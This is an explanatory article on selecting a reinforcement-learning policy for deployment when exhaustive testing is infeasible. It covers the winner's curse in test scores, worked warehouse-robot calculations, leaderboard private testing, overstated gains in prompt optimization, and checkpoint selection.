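# Choosing which reinforcement-learning policy to deploy when it cannot be tested everywhere

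## What is being decided, and why exhaustive testing fails

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Engineers have used this method to train game players, robots, vehicles and language models. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the trained agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. Training usually produces many policies, many of which look good, and somebody has to choose which one to deploy.

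In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) described the ideal procedure for choosing a policy: write a test for every situation a policy could meet, run every policy on every test, and rank the policies by a weighted average of the results. They said this is typically infeasible because there are too many policies and situations, and because some tests are long or need human participants. They worked with data from computer poker competitions and with the racing game Gran Turismo, and noted that a policy released in a popular video game may face hundreds or thousands of different players.

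### What a test measures

An *episode* is one run of a policy from start to finish, such as one race or one attempt to take a parcel off a shelf. Roboticists also call it a rollout or a trial. The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average return is the success rate.

A *test condition* is one setting in which someone tries the policy: a kind of weather, a track, an opponent, a user's request. (Many papers say "test case".) All the conditions a tester could use make up the *test pool*, and the *deployment distribution* is how often each condition will occur in actual use. With these terms, the *true performance* of a policy π is

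$$J(\pi)=\sum_{c} p(c)\;\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \pi, c\right]$$

where c is a condition, p(c) is the share of real episodes that will take place under it, R is the return of an episode, and the last factor is the policy's average return over endless repeats of that one condition. The formula follows the definition of expected return in Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who call a condition a "context" and require that it stay the same throughout an episode.

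There are two averages here, one inside the other. The inner one is over chance events within an episode, such as a gripper slipping, a camera image coming out noisy, or the policy itself picking among actions at random. Chance matters even in a simulator. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one robot policy twice through the same 200 simulated scenes, and 16 outcomes flipped. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) make the simulator's random numbers part of the test case so that a repeat gives the same result, but this can't be done in a real warehouse.

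The outer average weights each condition c by p(c), which someone has to forecast. Suppose one policy picks up 95% of boxes and 60% of soft bags, while another picks up 85% and 80%. If four items in five are boxes, the first policy wins by 88% to 84%. If half are bags, the second wins by 82.5% to 77.5%, though neither policy has changed. Morrill and colleagues had the same concern about a racing game, whose designers might decide late in development that leaving the track should count for more or less.

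A tester can't observe J exactly, so they estimate it with a *score*, the average return over a finite number of episodes. Even researchers working entirely in simulation have to approximate J with a score over many episodes. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) uses the average return over 500 starting states for each policy.

### Where the candidates come from

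A *candidate* is a policy someone is considering for deployment. One training effort can produce dozens without anyone trying, and most come from the training run itself. Training changes the policy gradually, and engineers save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. After a single run, Huang and colleagues could choose from 181 checkpoints saved 10,000 updates apart.

The last checkpoint is not always the best, because performance can fall as well as rise during training, so earlier checkpoints are serious candidates too. Echevarrieta and colleagues ran a widely used training method 30 times on each of seven simulated control tasks. They measured how far the current policy's performance had fallen below the best so far, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the average so far. The median drop was 2% in a simple landing task and 44% in Walker2d, where a simulated body learns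 to walk.

Different random seeds also produce different policies. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights or the order of the tasks. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of language-model agents that do machine-learning work, three runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in task order and random sampling. They ended at success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. But policies from separate runs may earn similar returns and still act and fail differently (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm whose policies learn by imitating people, found that one model started to move the arm with some seeds but not with others.

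Engineers also choose some settings by hand, such as the learning rate or the weights in the reward. Betten and colleagues say that practitioners commonly train more than one policy because these settings need tuning and training is random. Two combinations of settings, with five seeds for each and two checkpoints from each run, already make twenty candidates.

### Which is best, and how good is it?

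Choosing the best model and estimating how well it will perform are separate tasks, though people tend to confuse them because they seem able to do both from one table of scores. Sheldon (2014), in *Methodology*, a university lecture on testing statistical models, illustrates the difference with a story in which the US Postal Service uses a program to tell handwritten 4s from 9s and pays a dollar for each mistake. The service needs to know which version of the program will make the fewest mistakes, and how much money to set aside for next year's mistakes. The textbook page that Sheldon reproduces calls the first task model selection and the second model assessment.

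For policies, the error in answering "which is best?" is the *regret*: the true performance of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it this way for policies that recommend medical treatment. The error in answering "how good is it?" is the *overstatement*: the chosen policy's score minus its true performance. In symbols, with a hat for a score and π̂ for the chosen policy,

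$$\text{regret}=\max_k J(\pi_k)-J(\hat\pi),\qquad \text{overstatement}=\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$$

The error in choosing a policy and the error in estimating its success rate can each be large while the other is zero. Suppose two candidates have true success rates of 84% and 80%. An easy test that raises every score by five points gives 89% and 85%. The tester picks the better policy, so the regret is zero, but promises the customer a success rate five points too high. A fair but short test might instead give 79% and 80%. The tester then picks the worse policy and loses four points, though its score is exactly right. An error common to all the candidates doesn't change their ranking, even though it makes the promised success rate wrong. This is why Tang and Wiens say that scores used for choosing need not match true performance so long as they correlate well with it.

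Huang and colleagues encountered something like the easy test. The checkpoint they selected had scored 89.5% over 100 scenes per task. In a later evaluation with 200 scenes per task, it fell 6.5 points to 83.0%, while two other checkpoints from the same run scored 84.1% and 83.3%. If the larger test is close to the truth, the first score was badly inflated, but the selected checkpoint was at most about a point worse than the other two, which is within the sampling error. Their baseline, the unmodified robot policy, also fell, from 82.0% to 74.6%, so harder scenes probably account for most of the drop.

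The two questions also need different data. A tester can compare candidates under any conditions that don't favor one of them, but can't reuse those scores to estimate how good the winner is, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. This is called the winner's curse. The textbook recommends keeping a separate test set in a "vault" until the end.

### A warehouse robot with twenty candidates

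In a made-up example, a company wants a robot to pick items in a warehouse and has 20 candidate policies. Their true success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so most lie between 77% and 83% and the best is perhaps 85% or 86%. The test pool holds 1,000 conditions, which are combinations of item, shelf position, lighting and clutter. Each episode takes 2 minutes, including the time to put the item back.

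The exhaustive test runs every candidate in every condition. Once each is not enough, since a single success or failure says little about a success rate, so let the company run 50 episodes per pair:

$$20 \times 1{,}000 \times 50 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

At 2 minutes each, that is 33,333 hours, or about 3.8 years on one robot running non-stop. On eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year, it is nearly 17 years. Ten robots running non-stop would need about four and a half months, if they were identical and nothing broke. By then training would have produced new candidates, and the warehouse might be stocking different goods.

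The warehouse test's million episodes are more than 300 times the number in the larger of two laboratory studies on real robots. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a benchmark of 7 policies on 12 tasks, which aimed for 30 episodes per policy-task pair and came to 3,118 episodes. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports 50 real episodes for each combination of task, policy and condition, and 1,800 real trials overall. Simulation is cheaper, but the number of episodes still multiplies with each policy, task and scene. Huang and colleagues would have needed 72,400 simulated episodes to try all 181 checkpoints on 100 scenes in each of four tasks. They screened the checkpoints in stages instead and used 7,980.

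Fifty episodes per pair may sound generous, but it isn't. An episode that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent episodes divides the variance by n. The typical distance between a success rate in a test and the true rate, the *standard error*, is therefore

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}}\approx 0.057$$

or about 5.7 percentage points. So each of the 20,000 entries in the company's table would be off by several points. A candidate that truly succeeded 80% of the time in every single condition would still score 68% or worse in about 30 of the 1,000, and an engineer reading the table would go looking for weaknesses that do not exist. The candidate's overall average, meanwhile, would rest on 50,000 episodes and have a standard error below 0.2 points, far finer than anyone needs to tell these candidates apart. The exhaustive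 test manages to be too big and too small at once.

The company can more realistically run about 50 episodes per candidate in total, which makes 1,000 episodes, or 33 hours of robot time. If each episode takes place in a condition drawn at random from the deployment distribution, the same formula applies to the overall success rate, and the standard error is again 5.7 points. But suppose a candidate's success rate varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the tester saves setup time by drawing only ten conditions and running five episodes in each. The standard error then rises to 8 points, because repeats in one condition give no information about the others. How to choose a few conditions better than at random is a separate subject.

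An error of 5.7 points is nearly twice the 3-point spread among the candidates. If a policy with a true rate of 83% and one with a true rate of 80% each run 50 episodes, the worse one will score higher about a third of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. To reduce it to 1 point, the company needs 1,600 episodes per candidate, or about 44 days of non-stop running for all 20. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By the same standard, telling 80% from 83% takes about 2,600.

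So the company has to work in stages, doing little testing on candidates that are probably poor. It gathers the candidates and reserves some test data before anyone looks at a score. It narrows the list using logged data, a small set of test conditions and simulators, and tests only the finalists on the real robot. Then it searches for rare failures in the leading policy and estimates that policy's performance on the reserved data. Finally, it decides whether the policy should replace the *incumbent*, the policy or system now in use.

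## Why the highest-scoring policy is usually overrated

Suppose the warehouse company spends 50 of its 1,000 episodes on each of the 20 candidates and ranks them by success rate. The top candidate will typically score about 92%, but its true success rate will be nearer 82.6%, and a candidate further down the list will usually be better. Even when the tests are fair and run correctly, so that each score is right on average, picking the highest one produces this overestimate.

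### Where the bias comes from

A candidate's score is *unbiased* if its average over many repeats of the same test would equal the candidate's true performance. If the tester draws conditions at random from the deployment distribution, every candidate's score is unbiased, but any one score will still be a few points too high or too low.

Suppose two policies each succeed 80% of the time, and each one's test score is equally likely to be 74% or 86%. The higher score is 74% only if both policies were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, and 86% otherwise. A tester who reports the higher score therefore reports 83% on average, three points too high, even though each policy's own score averages 80%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a similar example.

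The same thing happens with any number of candidates, equal or not. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has a short proof. Let π* be the candidate with the highest true performance and π̂, as before, the one with the highest score. Then

$$\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no candidate is truly better than π*, so replacing J(π̂) with J(π*) cannot increase the difference. The right-hand one holds because no candidate has a higher score than π̂. The last expression is the error in the score of π*, and it averages zero because the test results don't affect which candidate is π*. The overstatement, at the far left, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if luck can ever lift another candidate's score above that of π*. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are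 independent or follow a particular distribution.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win and pay too much. In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, Harrison and March (1984) studied a single decision-maker choosing among options, and named the gap between the chosen option's actual and expected results "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler adopted the term, showed that the surprise is a disappointment on average, and called this the *optimizer's curse*.

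### How large the bias is

Estimating the size of the bias requires assumptions about the candidates and the errors in their scores. In the usual model, the candidates' true performances are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each score is the true performance plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation e. The errors are independent of each other and of the true performances. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses this model and adds an error common to all the candidates.

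The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), since independent variances add. The highest of K independent normal draws lies, on average, some number of standard deviations above the mean. Call that number κ_K. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top score}]=\mu+\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

How much of the winner's lead over the average is real? That depends on the *reliability ratio*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between candidates:

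$$\rho=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

In this model, a candidate that scores d points above the mean is truly better than the mean by ρd points on average. Animal breeders use the same rule: if a third of the variation in size is heritable, the offspring of unusually large parents keep about a third of their parents' lead. The expected true performance of the winner is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]=\mu+\rho\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

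and subtracting this from the expected top score gives the expected overstatement:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}]=(1-\rho)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}=\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

For the warehouse, μ is 80% and s is 3 points. With 50 episodes per candidate, e is 5.7 points, so the variance of the scores is about 9 + 32 = 41 and their standard deviation is 6.4 points. The top score should be near 80 + 1.87 × 6.4, or 92%. The reliability ratio is 9/41, or 0.22, so only 2.6 points of the winner's 12-point lead over the mean are real, and its true success rate is about 82.6%. The policy with the highest true success rate among the 20 would reach 80 + 1.87 × 3, or 85.6%. The company therefore overestimates its chosen policy by more than 9 points and loses 3 points by not choosing the best one. If its current policy truly succeeds 85% of the time, the company will switch to a worse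 one while believing it has gained 7 points.

With 500 episodes per candidate, e falls to 1.8 points and the reliability ratio rises to 0.74. The top score is then about 86.5% and the winner's true rate about 84.8%. The extra testing takes 300 more hours of robot time, raises the deployed policy's true success rate by about 2 points, and reduces the overestimate of that rate by more than 7 points. The same formulas give the other rows below, in percent and percentage points, with small discrepancies from rounding.

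| Candidates | Episodes each | Top score | Winner's true rate | Best candidate's true rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 87.4 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 92.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 96.1 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 200 | 87.7 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 500 | 86.5 | 84.8 | 85.6 | 1.7 |

The normal model is an approximation, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. In the 50-episode case, modeling the success counts exactly, with a similar spread of true rates, gives the top-scoring policy a score of about 91% and a true rate of 82.4%, so the approximation introduces little error.

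A few failed training runs can make scores look much more reliable than they are. Suppose 18 candidates are as described and two have collapsed to 40%. The standard deviation of the true rates over all 20 is then about 12 points, and the reliability ratio is 0.82. But the collapsed policies have no real chance of winning, and among the other 18 the ratio is still 0.22. A tester who used 0.82 would wrongly conclude that most of the winner's lead was genuine. Hu and Tang found in their own data that the normal model made scores look too reliable when a few candidates were disastrous.

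The assumption that the policies are independent is also doubtful. Checkpoints from one run tend to be similarly good or bad because each is trained from the one before. If they all share their run's quality, s must be the spread among those checkpoints, which may be much smaller than the spread between separate runs. A smaller s lowers the reliability ratio and increases the overstatement.

### Two quantities with one name

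Published figures for the size of the winner's curse don't all measure the same thing. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on randomized experiments such as comparisons of two web pages, separate two definitions. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's score minus the winner's own true performance, which is the overstatement. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true performance of the best candidate. These are the left and middle expressions in Ben-Haim's proof, and they differ by the regret:

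$$\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{selective}}-\underbrace{\bigl(\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\bigr)}_{\text{global}}=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret}}$$

In the warehouse, the selective curse is 9.3 points and the global curse is 6.4. The difference is the regret, about 3 points. Berman and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, to show that the global curse is also positive on average. So a promise of 92% would be too high even if the company happened to deploy the best of its 20 policies.

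The company needs the selective figure, because it will deploy the policy it picked. If it subtracted the global figure from the score, its estimate would still be 3 points too high. Berman and colleagues simulated several corrections for the bias and found that none was best for every purpose. Choosing the policy with the highest uncorrected score kept regret lowest, so corrections are useful mainly for estimating how well the chosen policy will perform.

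### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Adding candidates increases the bias, but each one adds less than the last. Going from 20 candidates to 100, at 50 episodes each, raises the expected top score by 4.1 points but the winner's true success rate by only 0.9, so most of the increase in the top score is luck. It also requires 4,000 more episodes. With the original 1,000 episodes, the company could instead pick five candidates at random and test each 200 times. The winner would truly succeed 82.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the winner of the 20-candidate test, and its score would overstate that rate by 2.3 points instead of 9.3.

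Uneven testing also distorts the ranking, because the policies with the noisiest scores tend to land at the top and bottom. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a theoretical paper on selection by fallible judges, describes ten bidders for an item worth the same to each, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about one time in 500. Similarly, if ten policies are equally good and the company has tested one almost exhaustively and the others briefly, the well-tested policy will almost never rank first.

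The bias shrinks as the candidates' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three options with equally spaced true values and estimation errors of standard deviation one. When the options are equal, the expected overstatement is 0.85. Their 2006 paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation and 0.05 for two. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced these two figures to a simulation mistake and replaced them with 0.54 and 0.21. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still reproduce the old table. The corrected figures show that even a clear winner needs adjustment. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the chosen option's estimated value is still too high by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation.

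Errors that affect every candidate equally don't contribute to the curse. In the two-candidate example, if both scores were always high or low together, the higher score would average 80% and there would be no bias. A tester can get part of this benefit by running all the candidates in the same conditions, so that an easy batch of items raises every score. If half of the error variance in the warehouse test came from shared luck, the expected overstatement would fall from 9.3 points to 6.0 and the winner's true rate would rise to 83.4%. Smith and Winkler point out that errors in opposite directions make the curse worse. Such errors could occur in a game where the candidates play each other, since one player's good luck is the other's bad luck.

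Shared errors still make the score a poor forecast, as they probably did for Huang and colleagues' robot policies. Other persistent errors favor particular candidates. For example, a language model that grades other models' answers may give long ones higher scores, which helps the most long-winded candidate in every episode. Running more episodes with the same judge doesn't remove that advantage, and adding similar judges hardly reduces it. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 cancel bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

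The curse can occur with only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a challenger that is truly worse than the incumbent by e, with a measured difference whose standard error is also e. The measured improvement is unbiased. But if the owner adopts the challenger only when it appears better, which happens about 16% of the time, the measured improvement in those cases is too high by 1.53e on average. With a standard error of 5.7 points, that is nearly 9 points. A team that tries many bad ideas one at a time and keeps whatever seems to help will record improvements that never happened.

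### Private tests of many language models

Language-model companies also choose among trained variants, and they have compared some of them on Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors type a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could privately test many variants there and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

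Singh and colleagues ran a small experiment to see how much scores could differ by luck alone. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the site that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but nobody can say how much of that 38-point gap reflected a real difference between the variants. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another.

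The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and puts the real bias at around 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed two effects of choosing from more variants: a company finds a better model, which is a real improvement, and it gets a luckier score, which is bias.

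That objection is correct, and the warehouse table makes the same distinction in its separate columns for "winner's true rate" and "overstatement". LMArena also replied that the two identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores didn't really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the winner's curse comes from differences that are only noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of the scores. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the formula with s set to zero gives an average bias of 6 points for the better of two identical entries and about 21 for the best of 27. LMArena's lower figure is based on more precise scores. The bias was probably real, far smaller than 100 points, and large enough to move a model past several competitors.

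New votes dilute the bias because they are cast after the variant is chosen and favor no variant. If the old votes stay in the average, the bias halves once an equal number of new votes have arrived. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 30, 2026, still lets every company test several variants before a release. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the release. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing every score and forbidding companies to withdraw any.

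### Reusing one selection set

The calculations so far assume one round of testing. In practice, developers make a change, test it, keep it if the score rises, and test the next change on the same data. The data they use to decide which changes to keep are called the *selection set*. A *held-out set* is test data that are not used for training or for choosing which changes to keep.

In October 2026, Hu and Tang published a study of what happens when a selection set is reused many times. Their candidates were written instructions for a language model, not trained policies. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The program scored these on the selection set and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction, a rule known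 as *greedy acceptance*. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final instruction's selection-set score with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

They fixed their hypotheses in writing before the main runs, which used small Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and eight random seeds per setting. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The failures shown to the model came from separate data, so a larger selection set changed only the quality of the scoring. The table gives results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. "True gain" is the rise in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, and "overstatement" is the final score minus held-out accuracy.

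| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, although the instructions got no better. The larger set made the score more accurate in every case, but it didn't always lead to better instructions. It did on TREC, while on GSM8K the difference was within the noise.

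In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on held-out items, so they could check the reliability ratio directly. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were improvements. With 16 selection items, the top version's true lead over its batch average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The normal model predicted these ratios with an average error of 0.064.

The model also accurately predicted the average overestimate for changes accepted in the first round of the main runs, before the selection set had been used. With 16 items, these changes looked 9.1 points better than they were, and the model predicted 9.0. Its predictions were much less accurate for single tasks. On Banking77, for instance, the overestimate was 12.9 points, based on four accepted changes, and the prediction was 7.0.

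From the second round on, the independence assumption fails because the current instruction was chosen partly through luck on the same 16 items. Averaged over the settings, and excluding any head start the first instruction had on those items, the current instruction's score was overstated by 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 after that. Each later change added 5.2 points, though, less than the 9.7 the model would predict for fresh data. Hu and Tang tentatively suggest that a new instruction has to match the current one's luck as well as its quality, so greedy acceptance becomes stricter over time and may reject real improvements. They call this *lock-in* and say that their data fit it but don't prove it. Drawing a new selection set for every round prevents the luck from carrying over, but the final instructions were no better in the one setting where they tried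 this.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help. One rule kept a change only if it passed a conventional significance test. With 16 items, hardly anything passes, and the small model changed its instruction only twice in eight runs on TREC. The rule lost 7.4 points of true gain there, and 12.3 with the larger model. Another rule chose the best version on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Averaged over all settings, its final instructions were 1.6 points worse than those of greedy acceptance. A third rule, which used earlier runs to estimate how often changes help, ended 2.1 points worse. Neither of these last two differences is statistically clear.

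A team improving a policy that already works is worse off than one starting from a single-sentence instruction, because there is less real improvement to find. Hu and Tang restarted the process from a good instruction with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the first four runs per task with 16 items, the measured gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0. With 256 items, the measured gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the true gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

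They also found this problem in GEPA, an existing tool that improves instructions automatically and returns the version with the best score on a selection set. When they started GEPA from its own best result with a 16-item selection set, the score rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A larger selection set corrected the scores but did not improve the instructions GEPA returned, because with the same number of evaluations it could try only 9 versions instead of 91.

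The winner's curse could be larger or smaller for trained policies than it was in this study. The study's answers had a fixed correct form, and the program scored each instruction once per item. A robot or a game player can succeed and fail in the same condition by chance, which adds separate noise to each candidate's score. Hu and Tang note that in their model this would make the winner's curse larger. But policies might also differ from each other more than rewrites of one instruction do, which would make it smaller. The figure of 13 to 20 points is specific to these tasks and to 16-item sets, but the same mechanism applies wherever scores are noisy and the highest-scoring candidate is kept.

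Hu and Tang found a way to get an unbiased estimate of the gain with few extra evaluations. They scored only the original instruction and the one in place after 19 rounds, using 64 items that had not been used to choose between instructions. This audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 items uses to score its candidates. Over 151 such runs, the selection scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, while the audit had no average bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so an audit of this size still can't show whether a particular run produced much of a gain. They estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred held-out items.

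## Gathering candidates and setting test data aside

A company can run an audit like Hu and Tang's only if it set the data aside beforehand. So before comparing any policies, it has to decide which ones to keep as candidates and what to use each test condition and random seed for.

### Why neighboring checkpoints differ

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* that, for simulated walking and running robots, an engineer cannot safely test one checkpoint and assume that others a few updates away perform similarly. They took 600 policies from three common training methods and gave each one 1,000 alternative next updates, which differed only in the random batch of data used. Then they ran every updated policy from the same starting position. The simulator and the policies had no randomness, so any change in return came from the update.

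For many policies, up to roughly one in ten updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Rahn and colleagues call the relation between a policy's parameters and its return the *return landscape*, and say that a policy lies in a *noisy neighborhood* if small changes to it make the return vary widely. Two policies with the same average return could have very different neighborhoods.

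A failing policy usually moved like a successful one from the same neighborhood and collected reward at the same rate, until it suddenly made a misstep and fell over or got stuck. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different position, which changes the next action, and over 1,000 steps these differences can build up. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) used chaos theory to show that in some tasks the landscape can be so jagged that it has no slope for training to follow.

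Rahn and colleagues measured these returns from a single starting position. A policy that falls from there may cope elsewhere, so a halved return in their test doesn't necessarily mean that true performance has halved. But large drops also appear in averages over several episodes. *For SALE* (2023) reports evaluations of TD3, a widely used training method, taken every 5,000 steps and averaged over ten episodes. Late in training, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten evaluations would be 50% worse than the current one. Published learning curves tend to hide such drops because they average over several training runs and smooth across successive evaluations.

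The size of the problem depends on the task and the training method. In a follow-up, *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured the standard deviation of returns after a single update. With PPO, another common method, it was 106 for a four-legged robot and 799 for the two-legged Walker2D. Changing PPO to penalize situations in which it predicted unusually extreme returns cut the Walker2D figure to 196, with comparable final returns, but raised the HalfCheetah figure from 265 to 413. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared how much random change policies could absorb before losing the ability to do their task. Policies from evolution strategies, which train by trying random changes to the parameters, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as PPO's, depending on how that loss is defined.

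A deployed policy usually receives no more updates, so a noisy neighborhood doesn't by itself make it bad. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy in a quieter neighborhood may handle unexpected disturbances better in use, but they didn't test this. A noisy neighborhood would matter more if the company planned to keep training the policy, or to compress the network to fit the robot's computer. Either way, an engineer can't use one checkpoint's score in place of testing its neighbor.

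### Which policies to keep

Saving checkpoints takes little work, but testing them takes a lot, and checkpoints from one run vary less than policies from separate runs. Rahn and colleagues blended the parameters of pairs of policies. When both policies came from the same run, the blend's performance rarely collapsed, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but it often did when they came from different runs. They conjecture that each run specializes in one family of behaviors. If so, twenty checkpoints from one warehouse robot's training run may all grasp objects in much the same way.

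The warehouse model gives an idea of what this costs. Suppose that the 3-point spread in true success rates consists of a 2.6-point spread between runs and a 1.5-point spread among the checkpoints of one run (variances add, so 2.6² + 1.5² ≈ 3²). The company tests each candidate 50 times and picks the top scorer. The formulas for the winner's curse then give:

| Candidates | Winner's true lead over the average | Overstatement |
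|---|---|---|
| 20 separate runs | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| 20 checkpoints of one run | 0.7 | 10.2 |
| 100 checkpoints of one run | 1.0 | 13.7 |

The 80 extra checkpoints improve the deployed policy by about a quarter of a point and inflate its test score by another 3.5 points. Adding candidates raises the best performance available, but the tester benefits only to the extent that the test can identify the better policies. New training runs improve the deployed policy more per test episode, though each run takes far more computation to produce than an extra checkpoint. A sensible compromise is to take a few widely spaced checkpoints from each of several runs.

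Those runs should include more than one combination of settings. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied the settings of three training methods and found that almost every one could have a large effect on the result. Some individual runs with unreliable settings also outperformed the best runs with settings that were better on average. Someone who needs a single good policy should therefore not discard a strong run because other runs with the same settings failed.

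### The last checkpoint as a baseline

The simplest way to choose a checkpoint is to keep the last one, which needs no test data. Any more elaborate rule should have to beat it. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tried to measure such a gain for language models. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, rather than reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error.

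The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points in observed accuracy. But in 60 runs on mathematics problems, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation questions gained only 0.01 points over the last checkpoint on independent questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, the gain was 0.09 points and the interval again included zero. These results are consistent with a small average gain from choosing on such tasks, but not a large one. On the mathematics problems, choosing by validation loss, a measure of how well the model predicts the example answers, was 0.7 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

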